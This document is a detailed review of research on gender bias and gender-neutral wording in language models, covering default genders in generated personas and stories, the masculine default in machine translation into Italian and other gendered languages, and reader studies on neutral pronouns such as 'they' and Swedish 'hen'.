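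Models from the same family can lean in different directions on different tasks. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models created personas from answers to a personality test. Two Llama models produced mostly men, unlike the Llama model in the German study. About 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced mostly women. GPT-3.5 leaned slightly the other way in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), where 172 of its 360 stories about nine occupations had a female main character. A default gender therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to another.

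Pikuliak (May 2025) found in *GenderBench* that 12 models from different companies behaved much alike on a wide range of gender tests. Newer models differ more, at least on one task. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models from May to July 2026. They showed each model a sentence in the style of a young child, such as one about a favorite doll or a Superman figure, and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. The score for each type of sentence ranges from 0, if the model always follows the stereotype, to 1, if it always goes against it, with a non-binary writer counting as half.

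| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to attribute a masculine sentence, such as one about a Superman figure, to a girl than a feminine sentence, such as one about a doll, to a boy. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out three pairs of sentences that stated the writer's gender. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini showed the opposite pattern and almost never attributed a masculine sentence to a girl. The other five models, including the three left out of the table, showed no clear difference.

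A model can score equally on both kinds of sentence and still follow stereotypes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 0.1 on each, so they followed the stereotype roughly nine times out of ten for both girls and boys. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is the newest model in any of these studies, and its successors may behave differently.

### Neutral descriptions and male guesses

Models that describe images can use neutral wording and still have a strong gender default. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (May 2026) showed this in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* by questioning four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the same pictures in two ways. They used 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, all showing workers with no visible face or other sign of gender.

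When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three models answered neutrally almost every time, as in "the person is arranging flowers". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes added a gender, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male. The researchers then told all four models to guess "male" or "female" in one word, and the table shows the range of their answers.

| Occupation | Women in the US labor force | "Male" answers |
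|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The models defaulted to male for hairdressers and babysitters, even though labor statistics and the usual stereotype both point to women. When asked to list visual clues before guessing gender, one model wrote that people associate flower shops with women but still answered "male."

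The second question excluded the best answer, that nobody can tell. If the software always picks the most probable word, the question can also make a slight preference look overwhelming. The percentages therefore show which gender the models favor, but not how strongly.

An image generator made most of the pictures, and image generators have their own gender defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Women made up 61.5% of the people in them, but only because the two programs had opposite defaults. A generator that shows most workers as men might give even a faceless hairdresser a man's build. Marin-Llobet and colleagues had a person remove pictures with visible signs of gender. They also got similar results with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, but did not repeat the test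 with photographs of hairdressers or babysitters.

The researchers also measured whether the models' internal numbers for each picture were closer to male or female words. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the numbers were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this difference shrank or reversed towards the final layers. A copy of one model from before its instruction training showed a milder form of the same pattern. The asymmetry in that model therefore existed before instruction training, which seems to have strengthened it while teaching the model to write "the person".

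### Stories for daughters and sons

A model can also treat girls and boys differently without choosing a character's gender. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, November 2026) analyzed 62,873 bedtime stories of about 100 to 200 words from 16 models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts varied the gender of the child who would hear the story, the family's country of origin and the storyteller (for example, a mother, an uncle or a teacher).

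The researchers counted words from published lists. In stories for sons, words about agency (initiative and achievement) were 8.5% more frequent, and words about communion (warmth and care for others) were 6.7% less frequent. This shift in balance toward agency appeared in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though for one of them the difference was too small to be certain.

The effect on a single story is small. Agency words occurred 32.1 times per thousand words in stories for daughters and 34.9 times in stories for sons, so a 150-word story would contain about 4.8 of them for a daughter and 5.2 for a son. No parent would notice that difference in one story, but over hundreds of such stories a daughter would hear slightly fewer agency words than a son.

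The word counts are also an imperfect measure of what happens in a story. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgments of warmth correlated fairly well with the counts (0.67). Their judgments of initiative correlated only weakly (0.25), possibly by chance. The evidence that daughters get warmer stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that sons get more active heroes.

Muthukumarana and colleagues did not record the main character's gender. The models may have given sons more male heroes and then described those heroes in stereotyped ways, or they may have adapted the plot to the listener regardless of the hero's gender. In the second case, calling every hero "they" would not remove the difference.

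## Neutral wording in translation and in languages with grammatical gender

The English sentence "The doctor said the nurse was tired" gives no clue to either person's gender. A word-for-word Italian translation can't leave both genders open, so the translator has to choose among four versions:

| Doctor | Nurse | Italian translation |
|---|---|---|
| man | man | Il dottore ha detto che l'infermiere era stanco. |
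| man | woman | Il dottore ha detto che l'infermiera era stanca. |
| woman | man | La dottoressa ha detto che l'infermiere era stanco. |
| woman | woman | La dottoressa ha detto che l'infermiera era stanca. |

Both the noun and the adjective for "tired" show the nurse's gender. If the doctor had arrived instead of speaking, the verb would show the doctor's gender too, because "arrivato" becomes "arrivata" for a woman. Someone who reads only the Italian can't tell whether the original specified a female nurse or the translator guessed.

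### The masculine default in translation

A translation model can choose a person's gender by using a clue elsewhere in the sentence or by falling back on its default gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measured both for translation from English into Italian. It used an existing set of 3,888 sentences such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair." "Developer" has no gender in English, but "he" shows that the Italian form should be masculine.

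The researchers measured the default gender by changing the pronoun to "they" and counting how often the models translated the occupation as masculine or feminine. They tested whether the models used the clue by comparing pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender. A model that translated every occupation as masculine would get the gender right in half of the sentences but in none of the pairs.

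The three models each had 7 billion parameters. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on examples of translation tasks.

| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine share when the source has "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Pairs with both genders right | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
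| Correct when the person is a man | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Correct when the person is a woman | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |

Llama 2's accuracy for men is high mostly because it would have chosen the masculine in most of those sentences anyway. TowerInstruct used the clue far more often, though its accuracy for men fell as its accuracy for women rose. The pairs Llama 2 got right usually involved occupations that people associate with women. Neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase ever used the feminine form of "mechanic".

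Manna and colleagues also measured how much weight the models' attention heads gave to "she" when generating the occupation in Italian. In one head, this weight was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase was between Llama 2 and TowerBase, although TowerBase's translations were no better than Llama 2's. TowerBase may therefore have detected the clue without using it to choose the word. The researchers did not alter the heads to test this, so the evidence is only correlational.

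The masculine shares in the table exclude translations in which the researchers' software found no gender, which would include neutral translations. The 75.2% for TowerInstruct is therefore a share of its gendered translations, not of all its translations.

All three models are small and old, but newer ones make similar mistakes. In two examples from September 2025, ChatGPT translated a housekeeper called "he" as "la governante", which is feminine, and a farmer called "she" as "il contadino", which is masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) reports a larger test, in which models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 translated 1,827 sentences about occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, into Spanish and French. The translations systematically favored masculine forms. Some models also translated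 sentences about men into Basque slightly better than matching sentences about women.

Sentences about occupations can evoke stereotypes, so a fuller assessment also needs other kinds of sentences. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) had a linguist label the people in a varied set of English sentences as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. The linguist then labeled the gendered words in two Italian translations, one by TowerInstruct and one by mBART, an older translation model.

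| Gender in English | Gender in Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | masculine | 215 | 221 |
| ambiguous | feminine | 35 | 29 |
| feminine | masculine | 8 | 25 |
| masculine | feminine | 0 | 2 |

When the models assigned a gender to someone whose gender was ambiguous, TowerInstruct used the masculine 86% of the time and mBART 88%. Misgendering was less common. Among the women whose gender appeared in the Italian, TowerInstruct rendered 7% as masculine and mBART 22%.

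The 215 and 221 cases include masculine generics as well as guesses about a particular person. For example, both models translated "they were completely convinced", said of some interrogators, with the masculine generic "convinti". Rescigno and colleagues count such forms along with the guesses because they do not accept the masculine as neutral. Someone who does accept it would want a separate count for individuals, where a masculine form is more likely to misinform the reader.

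A model can use both masculine and feminine forms for the same person. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct translated "dry" with a feminine adjective and "nice" with a masculine one, although both describe the same "you", so the translation is wrong whatever the person's gender.

Italian doesn't always require a choice of gender, however. In each translation, nearly 500 of the English referents had no matching gendered word. Italian sentences often omit subject pronouns, and some adjectives, such as "sensibili" ("sensitive"), are the same in the masculine and feminine.

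The masculine default also appears in translation into English. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation from languages without gendered pronouns, such as Finnish and Turkish. Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones in sentences about leadership and professional success. The researchers then trained mBART to write "one" when the gender was unclear, as in "One is helpful and kind." It was right 87.6% of the time on their test, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4, but it had learned this unusual use of "one" from the training examples. Its general translation quality also fell slightly.

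### Ways to avoid the choice

A translator has to reword the sentence about the tired nurse to keep it neutral in Italian. "Aveva bisogno di riposo" ("needed rest") avoids the adjective but still needs a noun for the nurse. "Il personale infermieristico" ("the nursing staff") fits any gender but refers to a group rather than one nurse. Neutral wording is easier in German. In "Die Pflegekraft war müde" ("The nurse was tired"), "Pflegekraft" ("care worker") is an everyday word for a nurse of any gender, and "müde" has the same form for all genders.

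Gender-neutral nouns in German and Italian still have a grammatical gender, but it doesn't depend on the gender of the person they refer to. The German "Pflegekraft" is feminine and the Italian "personale" is masculine. The Italian "la persona" is feminine even when the person is a man.

These are the main ways to avoid a masculine generic:

| Method | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | French "le lectorat" (the readership) instead of "les lecteurs" (the readers) | works only for groups |
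| General word for people | Italian "le persone pensionate" (pensioned people) instead of "i pensionati" | takes more words |
| Paired forms | German "Akademikerinnen und Akademiker" (female and male academics) | leaves out non-binary people |
| Combined form | German "Akademiker*innen", French "professeur·e" | uses nonstandard spelling |
| New ending or pronoun | Spanish "compañeres" instead of "compañeros", French "iel" instead of "il" or "elle" | is unfamiliar to many readers |
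| Recasting | Spanish "Hay pensionistas que…" (There are pensioners who…) instead of "Los pensionistas" | can change the meaning |

The asterisk in "Akademiker*innen" is the German gender star. It separates the masculine form from the feminine ending, and writers use it to include non-binary people as well as women and men. A colon or an underscore can replace the asterisk. An older form, "AkademikerInnen", marks the start of the feminine ending with a capital letter and covers only women and men.

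Paired forms are inclusive but not strictly neutral, because they mention two genders instead of none. They also become awkward when adjectives and pronouns must agree with both nouns.

Recasting can introduce an error unrelated to gender. The Spanish example in the table comes from a professional translator's neutral version of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The new sentence means that some pensioners favor this, which would be true even if most opposed it.

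### GeNTE and mGeNTE: when a translation should be neutral

A translator also has to know when not to use these methods. GeNTE tests translation from English into Italian with 1,500 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. In half of them, the English doesn't indicate anyone's gender, so the Italian should be neutral. In the other half it does, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", so the Italian should keep the gender. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of Italian language tasks that includes GeNTE, states the underlying rule that models should not generalize neutral wording to people whose gender is known or relevant.

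Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended the test to Spanish, German and Greek. The resulting test set, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences for each of the four languages. The original proceedings had too few sentences that were clearly about women, so the researchers changed the gender in some sentences to balance the gendered half.

The two halves need separate scores. Here is how three simple systems would do if they followed their rules perfectly:

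| What the system does | Ambiguous half | Gendered half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone neutral | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Makes everyone masculine | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Keeps stated genders and otherwise uses the masculine | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first and last systems have the same overall score, but the first omits a gender that the source states, while the last adds one that the source does not specify.

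*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on only the 750 ambiguous sentences in GeNTE, so it could not detect the first kind of mistake.

Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models from 2024, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on both halves. They prompted each model to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The prompt included four solved examples and a list of methods for neutral wording, but ruled out paired forms and new endings.

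In all four languages, the models could recognize when a neutral translation was appropriate but did not write one consistently. A model could label the sentence about pensioners as neutral and still translate "pensioners" as "i pensionati". The main difficulty on the ambiguous half was therefore finding neutral wording. A developer who wants neutral Italian has to check the translation as well as the label. Larger models made better use of the context in the prompt.

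Checking is difficult because a sentence can have many good neutral translations. The researchers gave 200 sentences to three professional translators per language, and identical solutions were rare, at 9.3% for German, 11% for Spanish and 14.9% for Greek. Word error rate against a single reference would therefore count many good translations as wrong. Software that only looks for gendered words avoids this problem, but it would accept the Spanish sentence that weakened the claim about pensioners.

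The test also leaves out sentences that need gendered wording for one person and neutral wording for another. For example, if "she" is the nurse in "The doctor said the nurse was tired because she had worked all night," a good translation would make the nurse feminine and the doctor neutral. Savoldi and colleagues edited such sentences so that everyone in them needed the same treatment. A model could therefore do well on both halves of the test and still fail whenever a sentence needs both kinds of wording.

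Finally, parliamentary speeches are formal, and readers accept neutral wording most readily in formal institutional writing. A phrase like "the member of the Commission" fits there but would sound strange in a text message about a friend.

### Masculine generics in French answers

Models also have to choose forms when they write directly in a language with grammatical gender. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on everyday questions and tasks in French that did not concern any particular person. The researchers then searched the answers for masculine generics, such as "les étudiants" for students of any gender.

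| | Prompts without masculine generics | Prompts with masculine generics |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one masculine generic | 27.6% | 78.6% |
| Masculine generics, as a share of nouns for people | 54–59% | 77–80% |
| Neutral nouns, as a share of nouns for people | 15–18% | 5–9% |
| Inclusive forms, relative to nouns for people | under 1% | under 1% |

The first row is an average over the models, and the others show the range between them. The rise in the first row exaggerates the effect of the user's wording, because a prompt containing "les étudiants" is about people, so the answer will probably mention people too. The second row avoids most of this problem and shows an increase of about 20 points. A user who writes masculine generics still seems to get more of them back, though the prompts also differed in subject.

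The models were not clearly worse than human writers. In two collections of human-written French answers, masculine generics made up 61% and 65% of the nouns referring to people. One of these collections had fewer answers with a masculine generic than the models did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only answers that mentioned people.

A grammar checker would accept a masculine generic in French because it follows the usual rules, but readers may still picture men. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues in which English speakers pictured groups according to stereotypes, such as women for beauticians. French and German speakers who read masculine plurals tended to picture men, even for stereotypically female jobs.

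The models rarely used the newer alternatives. Llama 3 8B wrote the most combined forms, such as "vendeur(euse)" for a salesperson, but it sometimes formed them incorrectly or added the ending to nouns that did not refer to people. None of the models used a pronoun like "iel" except to explain what it meant. When they avoided the masculine, they usually used a neutral noun like "personne".

### GeNRe: replacing French masculine generics

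A second program can remove masculine generics after a model or a person has written them. *GeNRe* describes a French rewriter that replaces plural nouns with collective ones, using a dictionary of 315 pairs. In "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" ("Avid readers fund the newspaper"), it replaces "lecteurs" with "lectorat". This noun is singular, so the article, adjective and verb must also change, giving "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal." The English sentence would not need rewriting, since "readers" is already neutral.

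Doyen and Todirascu, who also developed GeNRe, compared several versions on 500 sentences that they had rewritten by hand.

| Version | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 12.5% |
| Rules and dictionary | 3.8% |
| Neural networks trained on the rules' output | 5.4–5.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus, told which collective noun to use | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus, without the dictionary | 12.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the rules' output | 10.1% |

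The rules left about 30% of the original error, compared with about 5% for Sun and colleagues' English rules. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, handled the grammar well when the dictionary supplied the noun. Without the dictionary, it often chose unsuitable collective nouns or made them up. Asking it to correct the rules' output made the result worse, partly because it sometimes restored masculine generics.

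Some replacements made sentences less accurate. In a report about an armored vehicle, "destroyed by soldiers from Niger" became "destroyed by the army of Niger", which attributes the act of some soldiers to a whole institution. In a sentence about a king's debt, Claude replaced the merchants of Lübeck with "the business" of Lübeck. Collective nouns also replace only plurals, so they don't work for a single doctor or nurse.

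### Do German inclusive forms change what a model expects?

Inclusive forms are meant to make readers think of women and non-binary people as well as men. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) tests whether they have a similar effect on a German language model, Leo Mistral 7B. In one example, veterinarians are waiting on some steps, and the next sentence says that some of the ___ were in a good mood. "Veterinarians" appears in eight forms, including the masculine "Tierärzte", the feminine "Tierärztinnen" and "Tierärzt*innen" with a gender star. For each form, the study measures the probability the model assigns to "men", "women" and a neutral word for people in the blank. It repeats this with ten occupations and 44 pairs of sentences.

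"Männer" ("men") was the most probable of the three words after every form, even the feminine one. But all the inclusive forms made "women" and the neutral word more probable than the masculine form did. Among the inclusive forms, the gender star raised the probability of "women" most.

The match between the word in the blank and the form of the occupation had a small effect. It accounted for only 5% of the variation in the log probabilities, while the choice among the three words accounted for 33%. In the largest English model that Bartl and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the match accounted for 19%.

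"Some men" may be a more common phrase in German than the alternatives, which would make "Männer" probable whatever came before it. The increase after inclusive forms is therefore better evidence than the ranking of the three words. The test also limited the model to three options. When the researchers let it continue 160 texts freely, it often repeated the form it had just seen, and the bias toward men was weaker. An inclusive form in a prompt may therefore lead to more inclusive wording in the answer, but results from one small model are little evidence about German models in general.

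### Instructions in 42 languages

Developers can also use the prompt to tell a model how to handle gender. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2026 German study by Schmidt and Hess in which strict instructions to write neutrally substantially increased neutral and mixed forms. But instructions that work in German may be useless in Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender, or in Japanese, where speakers prefer nouns to pronouns. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* describes separate instructions that Microsoft researchers wrote for 42 languages and dialects.

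They started with the company's existing style guide for each language. Ten native speakers per language then rated how far they agreed with it, from 1 to 5, and commented on how to handle gender. The average rating was 4.2, and English got 4.7. These are some of the other results:

| Language | Agreement | Comments from speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 4.8 | neutral wording is simple |
| Russian | 4.5 | plural pronouns for one person sound very unnatural |
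| Greek | 4.2 | writers increasingly prefer general terms to masculine ones |
| Croatian | 3.9 | changes may produce malformed sentences and anger people |
| German (Germany) | 3.7 | speakers disagree about the gender star |
| Hebrew | 3.4 | dots or dashes inside words may disrupt reading |

One Croatian speaker compared the task to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". Speakers of several languages, including English, German and Arabic, expected some readers to reject neutral wording as political correctness.

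The German style guide recommended the gender star. Some speakers supported it, while others objected that the body in charge of German spelling had not accepted it. As a compromise, the researchers revised the instructions to tell the model to look first for neutral words, such as those ending in "-kraft" or "-personal". The model may use the star only if no neutral word is available and the user has already used the star. This follows the user's preference once the user has shown one, but users who would welcome the star won't get it unless they type it first.

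The researchers tested the instructions on meeting summaries in 27 of the languages. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as one in which a man, a woman and a person of unidentifiable gender discuss a new brand of soap. GPT-4o turned each scenario into a transcript in every language, and native speakers corrected the transcripts. GPT-4o then summarized each transcript twice, once with the instructions for that language and once without. Three native speakers per language judged the summaries.

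| Average across languages | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that assumed a gender without evidence | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries that gave someone the wrong gender | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Unsupported assumptions became less common in 96% of the languages. This is strong evidence that the instructions worked, but the improvement may be smaller for ordinary summaries. Both prompts told GPT-4o to "name and specify the gender of all participants" before summarizing. Without further instructions, this is practically a request to guess when a participant's gender is unclear. An ordinary request for a summary might produce far fewer assumptions even without the instructions, so there would be fewer to prevent.

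Wrong genders became less common in only 54% of the languages. They increased slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian. In Russian, the researchers call the increase slight in one place and very large in another. With only 20 transcripts per language, each summary counts for five percentage points, so a small increase could come from one or two summaries, but a large one is harder to dismiss. Russian past-tense verbs show gender, which gives a model many chances to make mistakes. Czech verbs do too, yet the instructions reduced errors considerably in Czech, so the cause is unclear. A company that used the instructions in Russian without testing them could make misgendering worse.

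Quality did not decline overall. It rose slightly in 65% of the languages and fell slightly in six others, including Hebrew, Korean and Swedish.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the summaries and compared its verdicts with those of the human majority. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as by chance. The human judges' average agreement with one another was 0.75. Between GPT-4o and the human majority, kappa was 0.42 for unsupported assumptions, 0.14 for wrong genders and 0.03 for quality.

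Simple agreement can be high even when kappa is only 0.14. Suppose the humans and the model each find a wrong gender in 14 of 100 summaries. With a kappa of 0.14, they would agree on about 79 summaries, mostly because both found nothing wrong. But the model would catch only about 4 of the 14 that the humans had marked.

GPT-4o's scores suggested that the instructions made wrong genders less common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, but human judges had found an increase in all four languages. When GPT-4o compared the quality of two summaries, its choice also depended on which one came first.

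Like ProText's scoring rules, the two gender measures seem to allow neutral wording for someone whose gender is stated. Sitaram and colleagues count such wording as misgendering when the person's gendered pronouns are known, and GeNTE's gendered half would detect that failure. The German instructions do require the model to use a real person's preferred pronouns, but the scores don't show how often it used them and how often it avoided pronouns.

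## When a neutral word costs less than a guess

If a summary calls a nurse of unknown gender "she", the pronoun will usually be right. "They" removes the risk of a wrong guess, but it may sound odd or leave a reader unsure how many people it refers to. The better choice depends on how likely "she" is to be right and how much worse a wrong "she" is than an unnecessary "they". Experiments on readers provide some evidence about the second point, though they don't produce a single figure for it.

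### What a wrong gender costs

Getting a person's gender wrong can hurt them. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. One participant with an androgynous name said that ChatGPT "kept substituting random women's names for mine". This participant also used ChatGPT to get past software that screens job applications, where a wrong name could do practical harm.

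The participants also read stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in February 2024 about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person". The stories about non-binary characters used "they", but many focused on struggles with gender, even when the prompt only asked about buying a car or applying for jobs. Non-binary participants called these stories condescending and stereotypical, a problem that counting wrong pronouns would not have detected.

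Non-binary participants disagreed about the stories written for the word "person". Some liked the lack of assumptions about gender, while others felt the stories overlooked people like them, and three took offense at the lack of diversity. But most of these stories weren't neutral. Of the 40 the researchers collected, 22 used "she", 15 used "he" and only 3 had no pronoun, so the reactions are poor evidence of how people feel about neutral wording.

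A masculine generic can also exclude readers whom the writer meant to include. *When He Doesn't Mean You* describes three studies in which people read a job description that used "he", "him or her" or "one", then rated how sexist it was and how excluded they felt. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (Renström, 2025), a review of research on Swedish and English, reports that masculine generics in job advertisements make women less motivated to apply.

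Renström also describes an experiment with employers' equal-opportunity statements. Participants from gender minorities felt more secure about an organization if its statement either treated gender as irrelevant or mentioned more than two genders. The wording made no measurable difference to the other participants. However, the statements did not refer to any particular person.

A wrong gender can also misinform people with no personal stake in it. Chestnut's 2010 thesis, *When I talk about a student…*, describes a 1980 experiment by MacKay in which people read paragraphs about someone of unspecified gender. When the paragraph used "he", 80% wrongly said the person was male, compared with 20% when it used an invented pronoun such as "E" or "tey".

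None of these findings measures how much it hurts someone when a text gets their gender wrong. Interviews with nine non-binary and transgender people can show that such errors matter to some of them, but not how often they cause serious distress. The harm probably also depends on the circumstances, since a stranger's single wrong guess may matter much less than the same mistake from a program the person has already corrected.

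### What a neutral word costs

*What do they mean?* (Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of the pronoun "they", including one in which 38 British students rated "them" as less natural than a pronoun that matched the person's gender but more natural than one that didn't. The students found "them" most natural when they had little expectation about the person's gender, less natural when they had a strong expectation, and least natural when they knew the gender. Readers therefore seem to find "they" most natural when the gender is unclear, which is also when a writer most needs a neutral word.

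Not every study finds this drawback. In another study from the same review, 40 native speakers of English rated sentences with "they" as highly as sentences with "he" or "she", even when they knew the person's gender. Their ratings fell only when the pronoun referred to someone the text had not yet mentioned. In a survey of 1,128 people under 40, 94% accepted "they" for someone of unspecified gender, but only 67% accepted it as a non-binary person's pronoun.

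In other languages, how much a neutral pronoun hinders readers depends partly on how familiar it is. *Beyond She and He* reports that Swedish readers slow down slightly just after "hen", a neutral pronoun added to the Swedish Academy's official word list in 2015, but still understand the text. In a Dutch experiment, neutral pronouns did not make a newspaper article about a non-binary person seem harder to understand. French readers, however, gave a text with "iel" lower comprehension ratings than one that repeated the person's name. About 71% of them knew "iel", but only 6% knew "al", and readers also remembered less of a text that used "al".

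Practice can make singular "they" easier to understand. Ye and Arnold introduced undergraduates to three characters, including Alex, who goes by "they". The students then heard stories such as "Will gave some water to Alex. Then they put down the batons." Here "they" could mean Alex or both people. Hearing singular "they" repeatedly made the students more likely to think an ambiguous "they" meant Alex. If ordinary readers adapt in the same way, the tenth singular "they" in an article will be easier to understand than the first.

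### Whether readers take neutral words as neutral

Readers may imagine a gender even when a word doesn't state one. In *Generic pronouns and sexist language* (1990), Gastil had 93 American students read sentences aloud and describe the images they brought to mind. The sentences used "he", "he/she" or a plural "they". "He" produced more images of men than either alternative, and Gastil concluded that "they" worked as a generic for both sexes. For the male students, however, "he/she" did not produce significantly fewer images of men than "he", so adding "or she" would not reliably have led them to picture women.

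Other experiments have produced very different results for "they". The table shows some of those that Batista da Costa and colleagues reviewed.

| Participants | Task | Result with "they" or "their" |
|---|---|---|
| 490 college students | invent a character | 46% female |
| 310 children and college students | make up a story | 18% female |
| 132 children | make up a story | 31% female |
| 471 children | finish a story | 44% male, 27% female, 29% inclusive |
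| 411 adults | choose a photo of a job candidate | 68% male |
| 123 adults | choose a photo of a scholarship applicant | no clear bias |

Batista da Costa and colleagues conclude that "they" has become more neutral over time, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. The study with 46% female characters is one of the oldest, from the 1970s, and the two photo experiments disagree although both date from 2019. The participants also differed in age and did different tasks. Children finishing a story about a student in the 1980s and adults choosing a photo of an estate agent thirty years later could give different answers even if the meaning of "they" had not changed.

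The photo experiments also offered different choices. The 123 adults could pick someone who looked neither typically male nor typically female, and their choices did not differ significantly from an even spread. This does not show that they had no bias, because a small study can miss a moderate one. The larger experiment, by Lindqvist and colleagues, used only photos of men and women. "The applicant" also led most people to choose a man, so avoiding the pronoun did not remove the bias. "He or she" and the neopronoun "ze" produced an even split, but about 60% of the participants had never heard of "ze".

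In Finnish and Turkish, the ordinary pronouns "hän" and "o" have no gender, yet readers who see a description of a person in either language tend to choose a picture of a man. Having only neutral pronouns therefore doesn't make readers picture men and women equally often. A pronoun's resemblance to another word may also affect whom readers picture. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* describes a study in which the German plural pronoun "sie", which looks the same as the word for "she", weakened readers' tendency to take masculine nouns as referring to men.

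Some experiments don't find the expected effects. Chestnut had 63 people listen to sentences with "he", "she" or singular "they" and then decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. If "he" brought men to mind, people should have recognized "brother" faster than "sister" after hearing it. Instead, men mostly recognized male words faster and women recognized female words faster, whatever the pronoun. This suggests that the effect either takes more than a fraction of a second to appear or is too small for this test to detect. The result doesn't refute the studies of images and stories, which used a different method.

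#### The Swedish experiments on "hen"

Tavits and Pérez (2019), in *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, tested the effect of using a neutral pronoun rather than reading one. Swedish adults wrote three sentences describing a drawing of an androgynous figure walking a dog, and each had to use "han" (he), "hon" (she) or "hen" (neutral). They then made up a first name for someone who wanted to run for political office, and answered questions about women and gay and transgender people.

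The first experiment had 315 participants and the second had 1,840. In both, people who had written "hen" were more likely than those who had written "han" to choose a name that wasn't male. For the second experiment, the statistical model gives an effect of 0.249 for "hen" and 0.587 for "hon". If half of the "han" group chose a name that wasn't male, the model would predict about 60% for the "hen" group and 72% for the "hon" group. By this measure, "hen" weakened the association with men, but less than the feminine "hon" did.

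In a third experiment, 1,238 people listed the first names they thought of when they saw one of the pronouns. For "hen", 32% of the names were unisex, 24% were male and 17% were female. For "han" and "hon", at most 1% were unisex. A 15-second limit did not significantly change the pronouns' effect, which suggests that people were not carefully choosing answers to please the researchers.

The evidence that "hen" changed political attitudes is weaker. Tavits and Pérez assigned the pronouns at random, but not the names. People who invented a female politician also held more favorable views of women and of gay and transgender people. They may have held those views before the experiment, and the views could have led them to choose a female name.

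Even if the whole chain is causal, its effect is small. In the second experiment, the effect of "hen" on names (0.249) multiplied by the link between names and attitudes (0.027) gives 0.7 percentage points on a scale of preference for women in politics. The researchers measured attitudes only minutes after the writing task, so the experiment can't show how long a change would last.

#### "People" and "men" in web text

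Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for a male bias in how writers use neutral nouns. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the contexts in which a word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and a similarity score of 1 means that two words appear in identical contexts. "Scientist" and "researcher" score 0.767, while "scientist" and "instead" score 0.036.

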